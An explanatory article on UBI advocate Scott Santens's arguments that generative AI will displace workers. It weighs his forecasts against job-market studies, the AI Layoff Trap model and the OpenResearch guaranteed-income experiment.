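# Scott Santens on generative AI and the case for basic income

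## Santens's forecasts before ChatGPT and what he said when it arrived

Scott Santens is an American writer who campaigns for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test or work requirement. He took up the cause in 2013 because he expected machines to do more and more of the work people do for a living. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. Since then, Santens has argued that generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code from a prompt, is what he had been warning about.

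Santens fears displacement, meaning the loss of a job, hours or pay because a machine or program does the work. A displaced worker may find another job within a month, perhaps a worse one. Displacement can therefore spread while unemployment stays low, which makes his forecasts harder to judge.

### From a Reddit thread to a foundation

In about 2022, Santens told Sydney Business Insights, a podcast from the University of Sydney's business school, that he came to basic income through a Reddit discussion about how fast technology was moving. A recommendation then led him to *Manna*, a novella by Marshall Brain in which automation can lead to misery or, with a basic income, to plenty. He has used the image of a fork in the road ever since.

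Readers fund Santens's work through Patreon, a site where people pledge monthly sums to writers and artists. Since January 2016 he has received at least $1,000 a month this way, which he calls his own basic income. His accounts of when he started working on UBI differ slightly. In *ChatGPT Has Already Decreased My Income Security, and Likely Yours Too* (2023), he wrote that he began blogging about it in 2014 and that his patrons' money let him drop everything else by 2016. In *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why* (2026), he wrote that he had worked on it full-time since 2013.

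His best-known reader is Andrew Yang, who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination promising $1,000 a month for every adult. In his book *The War on Normal People*, Yang acknowledges Santens as one of the people who shaped his thinking, according to *Scott Santens*, a Munk Debates speaker biography.

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Santens founded a charity, the Income To Support All Foundation. He had heard countless ideas for UBI projects over the years, and *Introducing the Income To Support All Foundation* explains that ChatGPT's launch made him choose two to support. The first, *Bootstraps*, is a documentary series about American households living on a basic income. The second, Comingle, is a payment platform whose members would each put in 7 per cent of their weekly income and take out about $50 a week. Someone who earned nothing would gain $50, and someone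 who put in $150 would give away a net $100. Santens hoped to have 100,000 Americans on it by the end of 2025. *Income To Support All Foundation Reaches $1.5 Million Fundraising Goal* (Santens, 2024) reports that the foundation raised $53,000 in its first year and $1.5 million in 2024, and that both projects were due for release in 2025.

Santens calls Comingle's $50 a week a small UBI, which is a looser use of the term than his 2017 definition. In *It's Time for Technology to Serve All Humankind with Universal Basic Income*, he required a payment big enough to put everyone's income above the poverty line. On the Sydney podcast, he required only that the money be unconditional, universal, regular and individual, and set no minimum amount.

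### Trucks, thinking work and the year 2025

Santens's most concrete early forecast was about trucks. In *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck* (2015), he started with 3.5 million American truck drivers and another 5.2 million people who work in the industry but don't drive. Drivers eat and sleep along their routes, so restaurants and motels depend on their spending, and the waiters and cleaners there spend their own pay in the same small towns. Including the workers who depend on this spending, he estimated that well over ten million workers were at risk.

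Santens collected several estimates for self-driving cars, including Morgan Stanley's forecast of full autonomy by 2022, and concluded that "massive disruption" would begin sometime between 2020 and 2030. He argued that self-driving trucks would come sooner than cars because they need to drive themselves only on highways and because the companies that own them would pursue the savings. Convoys of two trucks with one driver could alone eliminate the need for half the drivers. He saw the law as the only real barrier. He predicted a "quickly approaching horizon of over 3 million unemployed truckers" and thought technology might begin to upend the wider economy "as close as 2025".

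That barrier turned out to be technical as well. The trucking magazine CCJ recounted how companies slowly discovered that traffic, weather and other drivers are hard for a computer to handle, and how the 2020 target for self-driving cars slipped. Its contributor still shared Santens's view that highways are the easier place to start. In April 2022, Fortune still expected technological limits to keep human drivers in some role, and expected online shopping to raise demand for long-haul freight. The forecast loss of three million truckers' jobs had not happened by late 2026, though its window runs to 2030. Santens seems to have moved on from the forecast. The signs of disruption he listed in 2026 were scarce entry-level jobs, unemployed graduates and early retirements, and he did not mention truckers.

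His forecast about office work has aged far better. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Se-dol, one of the world's best Go players, years before most experts thought it possible. Later that year, in *Deep Learning Is Going to Teach Us All the Lesson*, Santens took the match as a sign of what was coming for jobs. He classified work as routine or nonroutine, and as cognitive or manual. Routine work of both kinds had stopped growing in the United States around 1990, he wrote, because a programmer can write rules for a task that never changes. Job growth since then had come from nonroutine work. Machines that learn from examples don't need written rules, so he thought they could stop that growth too, and that this could happen "any time now."

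One of his examples was Amelia, a call-centre program that in one company's trial resolved one call in ten in its first week and six in ten by the end of its second month. Another was Viv, a planned assistant that would fetch things from the internet for its users, so they would see far fewer advertisements. Seven years later he made nearly the same argument about his own website. Few people shared the worry in 2016, and Brookings, the Washington research institute, observed that serious concern about the automation of thinking work became widespread only after ChatGPT appeared.

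Most of the numbers in the 2016 essay came from other people, and Santens sometimes stated them with more certainty than his sources did. He wrote that an Oxford study had estimated "the automation of about half of all existing jobs by 2033". On the Sydney podcast he was more careful, saying that 47 per cent of jobs *could* be automated within twenty years. Carl Frey, an economist who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2023) in February 2023 that nothing close to half of workers had yet been replaced. Frey expected ChatGPT to increase competition among workers and so lower their wages.

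By then, lower wages had also become a large part of Santens's case. Before his 2017 speech at a software developers' conference in Malmö, Sweden, the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) published a summary in which he said that technological unemployment was "already here". In the speech, he said that machines had begun to displace people permanently in the United States in about 1990, leaving mostly worse jobs behind. Since then, he said, workers pushed out of mid-level jobs had competed for poorer ones and driven down the pay, and nobody should take comfort from a low unemployment rate.

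These texts contain two forecasts, which have to be tested with different evidence. If three million truckers lost their jobs, it would show in the unemployment figures within months, but a gradual shift into worse jobs might never appear there. The gradual shift fits the record since 2015 better, but it is much harder to refute because pay and inequality change for many reasons unrelated to machines.

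In February 2023 Santens wrote that from the beginning, in 2013, he had seen the fork coming "in the mid-2020s, where mass economic displacement would start happening". This is a recollection, but the truck essay gives it some support because he wrote "2025" there, seven years before ChatGPT. He was mainly thinking of vehicles at the time.

### The essay of February 2023

Santens published an essay on ChatGPT about ten weeks after its release, using himself as the first example. He expected people to ask AI systems questions instead of searching the web and clicking on links, so the pages those systems had learned from would lose visitors. Someone looking for a recipe, for example, would no longer need to visit a food blog. He thought links in the answers would not help much, because hardly anyone follows Wikipedia's footnotes either. Fewer visits would mean less income from advertisers,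 who pay for clicks, and from patrons, who have to open a page to find writing they like. He had mixed feelings because he would be glad to see ChatGPT spread the case for UBI, whoever got the credit.

A writer in this position can produce more. Santens considered using ChatGPT to go from between two and four articles a month to twenty. A writer can also build a loyal following that wants to hear only from that writer. Santens expected many to feed the algorithms outrage and falsehood, and advised against it. Those who manage none of this will earn less. Producing more works for one writer, but if all writers do it while readers have no more time to read, the average article gets even fewer readers, a problem Santens did not discuss.

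Santens then turned from writers to other trades. He argued that people who trust a chatbot's legal advice will hire fewer lawyers, and that people who can get a picture from Midjourney, an image generator, will pay fewer artists. He had illustrated the essay with Midjourney, and an AI system trained on his voice read it aloud. Even workers whom no program can replace have customers whose incomes may fall, and much of his economics depends on this point.

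Santens claims in the essay's title that ChatGPT "has already" decreased his income security. In the text, he supposes that perhaps one person asked ChatGPT about UBI instead of reading his blog and becoming a patron: "Let's say that's happened and I'm earning $2 a month less". He gives no figures for visits or patrons before and after ChatGPT's release. There may have been little to count after ten weeks, but without such figures the essay is a forecast, although its title presents the loss as having already happened.

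Santens has a partial answer, because the title refers to income *security*, and he writes that security "is a feeling". A person whose pay has not changed can still be worse off if they fear that it will. He had learned this from his own crowdfunding. On the Sydney podcast, he recalled that he did not know how insecure he had been until a few hundred dollars a month relieved his worry about food. For wider evidence, he cited a 2018 study in which a 10 per cent rise in a county's automation risk was associated with a 2.38 percentage point drop in general health and smaller drops in physical and mental health.

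This argument has some merit, because people do suffer from the fear of losing a job, whether or not they lose it. But a correlation across counties cannot separate the effects of that fear from those of other problems in places with many automatable jobs. And if insecurity is a feeling, an essay telling readers that their income is probably less secure than it was can cause some of the harm it describes. Read this way, the title is nearly impossible to disprove and gives little indication of whether ChatGPT has cost anyone money.

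### A fable against the pause

In March 2023 about 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems. They were worried about jobs and, Fortune (2023) reported, about a superintelligence that could threaten civilisation. Santens, who had warned about automation for ten years, responded on 5 April with a story, *The Fable of the Two-Headed Dragon-Tyrant and the UBI Missile* (2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote it from his prompts, and he edited it lightly. It adapts a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the dragon stands for death from ageing.

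In Santens's version, the dragon's two heads are Poverty and the Toil of Labor. Scientists offer the king a missile that carries both UBI and generative AI. The AI will make goods plentiful but also cut people's incomes, and the UBI will let them still buy the goods. Some townspeople ask for a six-month delay to study the risks. A man whose family has suffered under the dragon replies that six more months of poverty and toil will kill people too. The king's council grants that AI has its dangers but decides that the scientists have taken the necessary precautions. It lets them go on, and the missile works.

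GPT-4 wrote the fable's sentences, so no single one should be given much weight, but Santens chose to publish the plot, in which delay is the greater danger. The argument holds only because the missile carries both AI and the basic income, so the kingdom can't hold back one without holding back the other. In April 2023, however, companies were releasing AI without a basic income, and by Santens's own account AI without UBI makes many people poorer. A pause might have given a government time to prepare the payments. The fable also deals with the letter's fear of superintelligence simply by having the council trust the scientists to be careful.

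### "This moment has arrived"

Two years later, in a 2025 interview with the newsletter Forward Future, Santens said of AI that, with cheap models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek following one after another, "There will not be any slowing of this down." Wentz wrote up the interview in *AI, Automation, and the Urgent Case for Universal Basic Income*.

He also explained why he did not expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones this time. Earlier machines took over physical and repetitive work. "We're automating cognitive labor, decision-making, and even creativity," he said, which leaves displaced workers with fewer kinds of work to move into. He had made the same argument in his 2016 essay, but now he described the automation as under way. In 2025 he said of ChatGPT's release that "This moment has arrived", but he still spoke of the job losses as coming, saying "we're going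 to start seeing economic displacement as a result". By 2026, when he launched a pledge for AI leaders, he wrote that the disruption was already affecting pay as well as hiring ("It's here").

Santens rejected both the idea that work is ending and the idea that everything will be fine in *A.I. Will Not Displace Everyone, Everywhere, All at Once*, written in the spring of 2023. He claims that he foresaw machines able to do thinking and creative work, that he expected mass displacement to start in the mid-2020s, and that it has now started. He was right about the machines, and earlier than most. Judging whether mass displacement has started requires figures on jobs and pay since 2022.

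## How Santens thinks AI will cut jobs, wages and spending

In Santens's 2023 essay on displacement, job losses start with AI making workers better at their jobs. Whether a firm then hires or cuts staff depends on demand. Santens imagines a call centre with 100 employees, where AI helps staff deal with calls faster. If the average wait falls from 30 minutes to 3, the firm takes business from slower rivals and may even hire. If the wait falls from 10 minutes to zero, staff sit idle between calls. Unless the firm finds more customers, it can let 50 people go or stop replacing those who leave.

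Santens also cited a real case, a Fortune 500 company where AI made support agents 14 per cent more productive and the least skilled agents 35 per cent more productive. After a 14 per cent gain, 88 agents can do the work of 100, so the firm needs 14 per cent more work to keep everyone busy.

Santens then follows one worker, Jim, whose employer becomes 25 per cent more productive, finds no new customers and dismisses him. Jim gets $1,500 a month in unemployment benefit for four months. Santens thinks Jim might find better work but will more likely take a job that pays less. Competition for such jobs lowers their pay, as Santens argued in 2017. People who earn less also spend less, so other firms lose customers and cut jobs too. Santens thinks this spiral might leave 120 million Americans in work instead of 165 million, a fall of 27 per cent, but he gives no calculation for the figure.

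In a parallel universe, Jim has a UBI of $1,200 a month. His neighbours have one too, so his employer may have enough customers to keep him. If he does lose his job, his income still won't fall below $1,200 a month.

The money that the call centre saves goes to its owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices, so total spending falls only if they spend less of it than the workers would have. Santens does expect the gains to concentrate in few hands, and Axiotes, Woodruff and Santens argue in *Basic Income and AI-Induced Unemployment* that employers struggle to find customers when people can afford only basic needs. A fall in spending is plausible when the savings go to rich shareholders as profit, but less so where competition forces prices down.

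Santens doesn't expect work to end, because he thinks people will keep paying for human work as long as they have money. His example is New Orleans, his home city, where restaurants hire live bands for brunch although recorded music costs almost nothing. A Carnegie Endowment paper sorts opinion on AI and jobs into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the patient expect decades of gradual change, and the excited expect more new work than lost work. His predicted dates put him among the alarmed. By January 2026 Santens (2026) had added that employers can hold pay down without replacing anyone, because a credible threat of replacement weakens workers' bargaining power.

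### Where the 10 to 25 per cent comes from

In December 2025, Santens wrote in *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, a reply to the journalist, that disruption of 10 to 25 per cent was no longer "speculative fantasy", and he listed five estimates in support. He put the list under a heading that refers to "job loss", but none of the three figures in that range measures job loss.

The World Economic Forum's 22 per cent counts jobs created as well as jobs lost. Its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecasts 170 million new jobs worldwide by 2030 and the loss of 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. The new jobs equal 14 per cent of today's employment and the lost ones 8 per cent, according to Worktech Academy's *Jobs market set for major disruption says World Economic Forum*. Not all of the losses are due to AI, since the forecast also covers the green transition, ageing populations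 and political uncertainty.

The lower end of the range comes from MIT researchers, who estimated that current AI could do tasks worth 11.7 per cent of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion according to Fortune (2025). *The Iceberg Index* (2025) defines the measure as the value of work that AI can technically perform, whether or not employers use it for that work. Santens correctly described it as an overlap in technical capability but still counted it as disruption.

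For the upper end, he relied on a study by the Gerald Huff Fund for Humanity, a charity that promotes UBI and has Santens on its board. He called it a joint publication with the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. The Fund also calls it that in Basic Income Today's *Is your job at risk due to AI?*, where it credits the foundation with designing the model. But in its press release, *45 Million U.S. Jobs at Risk from AI*, the Fund names itself as the funder and the foundation only as a provider of data. In the same release, it calls for a UBI and quotes Santens in support.

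The study scores 745 occupations on how likely AI is to automate their tasks and how many new roles it might create, subtracts one score from the other and weights the result by employment. The Fund writes in the overview, *AI @ Work* (2025), that AI will "affect" about one job in four and "disrupt" 45.3 million, while a table lists "estimated job losses" by industry. A reader can't tell whether the one in four are jobs that would disappear or jobs that AI would affect in some other way.

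The two remaining estimates measure work rather than jobs. McKinsey estimated that automation could replace 30 per cent of American working hours by 2030. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could replace a quarter to a half of the work in two-thirds of jobs, which is 17 to 33 per cent of all work.

A more direct estimate of job loss appeared in March 2026, when The Fletcher School at Tufts University estimated that 9.3 million American jobs were at risk of displacement within two to five years. The estimate ranges from 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on how fast firms adopt AI, according to WrittenlyHub's *Tufts University Study Shows Content Professionals Among Most at Risk from AI*. That is about 6 per cent of the 165 million workers in Santens's essay, with a range of 2 to 12 per cent. Only the top of that range overlaps with Santens's 10 to 25 per cent. His figure may be a fair guess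 at how many people will see their work change, but on the evidence he lists, it is too high as a forecast of lost jobs.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The best evidence for Santens's view concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford track employment through payroll records. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) reports that their 2025 results showed a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in those occupations held steadier. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that their 2026 results still show a substantial decline for the young and no comparable gap for experienced workers.

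Firms seem to be doing this quietly. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that companies adopting AI reduced junior employment mainly by hiring more slowly rather than by dismissing people. Santens's call centre could have done the same. His model also helps explain why firms are hiring fewer novices even though AI improves novices' output most. If five beginners can do the work of nearly seven, a firm with no extra work needs fewer beginners.

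There are also signs that workers are competing for jobs below their level of experience. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) collects figures from the job site Indeed showing that in May 2026 American entry-level postings were 7.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7 per cent higher. About three-quarters of applications for entry-level jobs came from people with at least three years' experience. But experienced people apply for junior jobs in any weak market, and the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of young workers' trouble to a slowing economy and a skills mismatch. By the spring, employers had also gone from planning a 2.4 per cent cut in hiring from the class of 2026 to planning a 5.6 per cent rise.

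Other researchers find little or no effect on employment. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites a 2026 study of workers aged 20 to 29 that found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and employment after allowing for remote work and a recession. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes, as its title says, a decline that began before people used generative AI, so generative AI can't have caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, that found no discernible effect on overall employment.

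There is less evidence on pay, though one result in the same report is close to what Santens feared for himself. In the four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one freelance platform fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent. His claim that firms would need fewer people for some kinds of work therefore has decent support, and his claim about wages has a little. Nobody has yet shown the wider fall in spending, and job losses so far are nowhere near the 45 million.

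### Ten firms and their customers

In March 2026 two economists gave the spending argument a mathematical form in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). They argue that firms would go on replacing their workers even if they all knew it would lose them customers, because each firm keeps the whole saving from a layoff but bears only a small part of the resulting loss in sales.

In an example that uses the authors' illustrative proportions, ten identical firms each employ 1,000 people, who each do one task a day. A worker costs $100 a day and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so is $70 a day poorer. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, so the ten firms together lose $35 a day in sales. The firm that automated the task loses a tenth of that, $3.50, and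 its nine rivals lose the other $31.50.

Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the work rises evenly from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A firm gains $66.50 from each layoff before that cost ($70 saved, less $3.50 in lost sales), so it automates 665 tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full $35 in sales that each layoff costs them as a group, and stop at 350. Each would then make $6,125 a day more than if nobody had automated, compared with only about $1,160 more when they all automate 665. A firm that holds back alone does even worse, because it gives up the savings and still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

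If everyone also gets a flat $40 a day, people spend more and every firm's sales rise. But someone who loses a $100 job gets the $40 both before and after the layoff, so they lose as much income as they would have without the payment. One more layoff still costs the ten firms $35 and the firm responsible $3.50, so each firm still stops at 665. This is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that UBI can't correct the problem, although they grant that it protects living standards. They think it could even make the problem worse, because higher sales attract new firms, and with more firms each bears a smaller share of the loss from its layoffs.

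The share of lost pay that is recovered, η (eta), does affect the decision. It is 0.3 in the example so far.

| Share of lost pay recovered (η) | Sales lost by all ten firms per layoff | Tasks each firm automates | Tasks that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 650 | 200 |
| 0.3 | $35 | 665 | 350 |
| 0.6 | $20 | 680 | 500 |
| 1 | $0 | 700 | 700 |

Raising η slightly increases layoffs here, because each one loses the firm fewer sales. The gap between the actual and best number of layoffs closes because layoffs do less harm, which raises the best number. To reduce layoffs, the authors propose a Pigouvian tax, which makes whoever imposes a cost on others bear it. A charge of $31.50 per automated task would make each firm stop at 350.

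Santens noted in 2023 that low wages make automation less attractive, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree. But wages that fall far enough to end the layoffs still leave workers with little to spend, which is close to Santens's own description of people bidding down their pay.

The authors write that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale needed for the trap to close, and that the sign to look for would be profits that shrink during mass layoffs. Their basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' goods. If owners do spend some, the gap narrows, and if they spend enough, it can disappear.

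### Does a basic income change the firm's decision?

Santens agreed that the trap exists but rejected the conclusion about UBI. In a reply for the newsletter Forward Future, he argued that the authors found no effect on behaviour because they had defined UBI as something that can't affect it. He pointed to their caveat that the result is not a judgement on all UBI designs. He wrote that a secure income lets people retrain, start a business or wait for a good job instead of taking the first bad one, all of which raise η.

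He is right that the model leaves this out, but he assumes that it happens, which is an empirical question. Someone who waits six months for a better job earns nothing in the meantime, so η could fall before it rises. The flat payment is also less arbitrary than he suggests, because a universal basic income pays people the same amount whether or not they work.

His evidence comes from Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. By his account, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect on overall employment and a small rise in part-time work, consistent with extra spending in local shops. That is a good answer to the claim that cash for all makes people stop working. But it is weak evidence about η, because the study didn't follow laid-off workers to see how much pay they recovered. The model also already includes extra local spending, through the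 flat payment, and the dividend is far too small to live on. Trials that track hours and job searches, such as the one run by the nonprofit OpenResearch, come closer to testing his claim.

Santens could have drawn a stronger reply from his own 2023 essay. In that essay, Jim eventually earns $70,000 again, receives a UBI of $14,400 and pays $7,000 more in tax to help fund it. If that tax falls on earnings, Jim stops paying it when he loses his job, so the layoff costs him $63,000 instead of $70,000. The UBI and its tax together offset a tenth of his lost pay, even if he doesn't change how he looks for work. In the ten-firm example, this would raise η from 0.3 to 0.4 and the best number of automated tasks from 350 to 400. The effect is modest, but it doesn't depend on assumptions about retraining or new businesses.

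The larger disagreement is about where the harm comes from. "Automation isn't pollution", Santens wrote. He argues that a layoff hurts other firms only because people depend on jobs for their income. He would rather end that dependence than slow the machines, which he wants to go "as fast as they safely can". The table partly supports him, since at full recovery the firms' own choice is also the best one. But $14,400 a year is about a fifth of what Jim earned, so a floor at that level would prevent much hardship but leave workers like him dependent on jobs for most of their income.

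### A tax that firms could avoid

On 15 September 2026, Santens endorsed the tax in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (Santens, 2026). He proposes charging companies for the economic damage their automation causes unless they share the gains. Companies could share them by giving workers a four-day, 32-hour week at full pay, cutting prices for customers, or paying a "Displacement Dividend" to the people they replace. The plan would also begin a move to public health insurance for everyone.

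The shorter week fits Jim's case exactly, because a firm that is 25 per cent more productive can produce in 32 hours what used to take 40. It could keep everyone at full pay and lose no output. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok similarly suggested declaring an "AI dividend" in the form of more holidays, whereas Santens uses the phrase for cash.

In September Santens explained the tax using the example of a factory that pollutes a river, and wrote that "the same logic applies to automation". This is hard to reconcile with the statement that "automation isn't pollution". He had previously wanted to tax automation to pay for a dividend, but now he called the revenue a side effect and said the purpose was to change incentives.

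The exemptions repair part of the contradiction. A firm that moves to a four-day week at full pay takes no wages out of the economy, so by the logic of the trap it owes no tax, however much it automates. Santens would in effect be taxing lost pay, which he had said causes the harm. Lower prices are a weaker reason for exemption. They leave customers with money to spend elsewhere, but Jim still has no wage, and competition may have forced the firm to cut prices anyway. A firm that moves to the shorter week and keeps its whole wage bill also has less reason to buy the AI, so automation might be slower than Santens would like.

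The Displacement Dividend is for displaced workers, which is in tension with Santens's case for universality. In his reply to Porter, he attacked means-tested benefits for their paperwork and stigma and for missing the people who need them most, and in January 2026 he asked for a floor "that is there before people fall" in place of "a maze of conditional programs". He justifies the exception by saying that displaced workers often trained their replacements, because the AI learned from their emails and reports. He presents the money as something extra for them, so it can add to a UBI without contradicting his case for one.

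The Displacement Dividend would also work well in the model, because money that goes only to people who lose their jobs raises η directly, which a flat payment doesn't do. But someone has to decide who was displaced. If companies are mostly cutting junior jobs by not hiring, many of the people who lose out never had a job to be dismissed from. A 22-year-old who sends a hundred applications and hears nothing would get a UBI but no Displacement Dividend.

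## His answers to Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other AI leaders

Several AI company leaders have predicted that their products will make a basic income necessary. Santens agrees and asks what they have paid towards it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a better answer than most because he backed one of the largest cash experiments in American history. Santens puts Altman's contribution at $14 million. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through OpenResearch, which Altman backs. Both figures may be right, since their sum, $38 million, is close to the total.

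### What $1,000 a month did to work and earnings

Two nonprofits, one in northern Illinois and one in north central Texas, made the payments. They enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40, with an average household income of about $29,900 a year. Of these, 1,000 chosen at random received $1,000 a month with no conditions from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as the comparison group, so the experiment measures the effect of an extra $950 a month, or $11,400 a year.

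Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that people who got the larger payment worked and earned less than the comparison group. Their latest version, from January 2026, gives these figures:

| Measure | Comparison group | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| In work, from surveys | 74% | −2.3 percentage points |
| In work, from state records | 61% | −6.6 percentage points |
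| In work, both sources combined | 63% | −4.1 percentage points |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Own yearly income, without the payments | $33,500 | about −$1,800 |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | $48,200 | about −$3,200 |

The state records come from employers and leave out much freelance and gig work, while the surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. The researchers prefer the combined figure of 4.1 points. Household income fell by more than the participants' own income because their partners cut their hours by about the same amount. For each extra dollar received, the household earned about 28 cents less.

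These results are also relevant to what Santens said in his reply to *The AI Layoff Trap* about retraining, new businesses and waiting for a good job. Recipients spent longer out of work, an average of 8.6 months at a time instead of 7.8, but the jobs they held were no better. Their average hourly wage was 13 cents lower, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. More recipients had an idea for a business, but no more had started one, and they earned no more degrees. The people in the study were poor and mostly young, and few could have lost a job to AI, because the payments ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release. An accountant whose firm replaces her with software might use the money differently. Still, this study is the best test so far of Santens's claim about better jobs, and its results don't support him.

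### A small drop, or a substantial one?

Santens responded to the first version of the results in *Did Sam Altman's Basic Income Experiment Succeed or Fail?* (2024). In that version, employment fell by 2 percentage points and work time by 1.3 hours a week. He calculated that the drop in hours equalled about 15 minutes a workday, or eight days off a year, and pointed out that Americans would still have less paid holiday than people in any other rich country.

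The conversion is correct, but an average of eight days doesn't mean everyone took eight days off. Vivalt and colleagues think most of the effect came from people not having a job at all. Santens himself makes a similar objection to averages, writing that if half of a hundred people slap you twice and the rest don't touch you, it is unfair to treat each of them as having slapped you once.

Santens argues that only some groups worked less. The report he quotes found that single parents were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be employed and worked 2.8 fewer hours a week. People under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to be employed and worked 1.8 fewer hours. The report found no statistically significant effect for people over 30 or for everyone who wasn't a single parent. Santens turned this into "no reductions in work" among people over 30 or without children.

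That goes further than the evidence. A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it, and in a small group chance can produce large differences. In the surveys, the fall in employment for the whole sample was 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2. By the usual rule, an effect must be about twice its standard error to be significant. Half the sample would have a standard error of about 1.7, so the fall would need to reach about 3.3 points. If the payments had cut employment by 2.3 points in both halves, each half would usually show "no significant effect". Vivalt and colleagues warned in their September 2025 version that most of their subgroup estimates were too imprecise to rule out the effect found in the full sample.

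The evidence for a difference by age is stronger than the evidence for a difference by parenthood. The researchers planned to compare age groups before they saw the data, and in 2026 they still concluded that older participants changed their work very little. They had not planned to compare participants with and without children, and dividing a sample in enough ways will produce some group that stands out by chance.

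Single parents "aren't working less", Santens writes, because they have exchanged paid work for unpaid childcare. But the time diaries that participants kept on a phone app show no increase in childcare across the whole sample, and are precise enough to rule out even small changes. Participants spent most of the extra time on leisure. An increase among single parents alone might not show up in the average for the whole sample, so the diaries don't refute him, but he offers no measurement of his own.

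He attributes "a lot" of the drop in work hours among people under 30 to education, but not all of it, and quotes the report's statement that education alone would not account for the difference. In the 2026 paper, people under 30 spent about 0.6 more hours a week on college courses. That would explain about a third of the 1.8-hour drop in work, though the increase in coursework is uncertain.

The essay never mentions earnings, though the magazine Reason reported in 2024 that they had fallen by about $1,500 a year and quoted Eva Vivalt, a co-author of the study, calling the effect on household income "pretty substantial". The fall matters to Santens's case because a UBI that lowers earnings also lowers the tax revenue that helps fund it. He could have answered that the tax loss in this study was small. The researchers estimate it at about 4 cents for each dollar paid out, because people on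 low incomes pay little tax.

Elsewhere he rightly points out that the people in the study with higher incomes, who cut their work most, would gain less under a real UBI because they would also pay more tax. He calculates that with a 10 per cent tax on earnings, the best-off group would have gained $687 a month instead of $1,000, and would have had less reason to cut back. He grants that the tax itself would discourage some work.

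### Scattered payments and whole towns

Santens also objects to the study's design. It paid a thousand people spread over nineteen counties, too few to make a noticeable difference to any shop's sales. He argues that if everyone in a town had been paid, local businesses would have had more customers and hired more staff. One participant lived in a rural area, had an unreliable car and couldn't find work nearby. Santens suggests that a job might have appeared for her if her neighbours had received the money too. He therefore wants more saturation pilots, experiments that pay everyone in a community, and cites Alaska's yearly dividend as the nearest thing to one.

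Vivalt and colleagues agree that their study can't show what would happen at scale, but the effects it misses could be good or bad. Donors' money is new money for a town, whereas a national UBI funded by taxes takes spending power from some people as it gives it to others. Total spending rises only if those who gain spend more of it than those who pay would have. Employers might also find it harder to fill the new jobs if everyone in town needed a job a little less. A saturation pilot funded from outside would probably make the policy look better than it is, because it would show the extra customers but not the taxes.

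Other trials give Santens more support. He cites one in Los Angeles whose recipients were more likely than the comparison group to find full-time work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers 30 randomised American trials and reports an average rise in employment of 0.8 points. Only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more. The OpenResearch study, which points to a modest fall in work, deserves more weight than a typical small pilot because it was larger than most, paid more for longer, and its researchers could check what people said against their employers' records.

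Santens's second defence is that people who work less with a basic income do so "because they have the freedom to do so", and freedom is what he wants the money to provide. The researchers similarly say that recipients' choices showed how much they value time away from work. If AI leaves too few jobs to go round, a few people choosing to work less would also ease the competition for everyone else. But the argument from freedom applies equally to a fall of 2 points or 4, so it fits awkwardly with the pages he spends showing that hardly anyone cut back.

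### Universal high income

Elon Musk began saying in September 2023 that if AI goes well, nobody will need to work and everyone will have a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has since used the phrase too. Santens replied in *Universal Basic Income or Universal High Income?* (2024) that a basic income can also be high. "Basic" means the payment is a base to which people add other income, so a UBI of $100,000 a year would still be a UBI.

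His more serious complaint is about timing. Musk had treated the payments as something to start after the jobs have gone. Santens thinks the word "high" helps him delay them, because a high income for everyone is unaffordable today and so Musk doesn't have to be taxed for it yet. Santens proposed starting immediately with $15,000 a year for each adult and $5,000 for each child. A couple with two children and $50,000 in earnings would then have $90,000 before tax.

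A high income is far off, judging by the figures in his essay. He put American output in 2024 at $6,900 a month per person, or $82,800 a year, so paying everyone $100,000 a year would have taken more than the entire economy produced. He guesses that a UBI could safely take between 18 and 33 per cent of output, because beyond some point too little would be left to reward work. At 33 per cent, a payment of $100,000 would require an economy about 3.7 times as large per person. Santens would let the share rise as machines do more of the work, perhaps to half, which would still require an economy 2.4 times as large.

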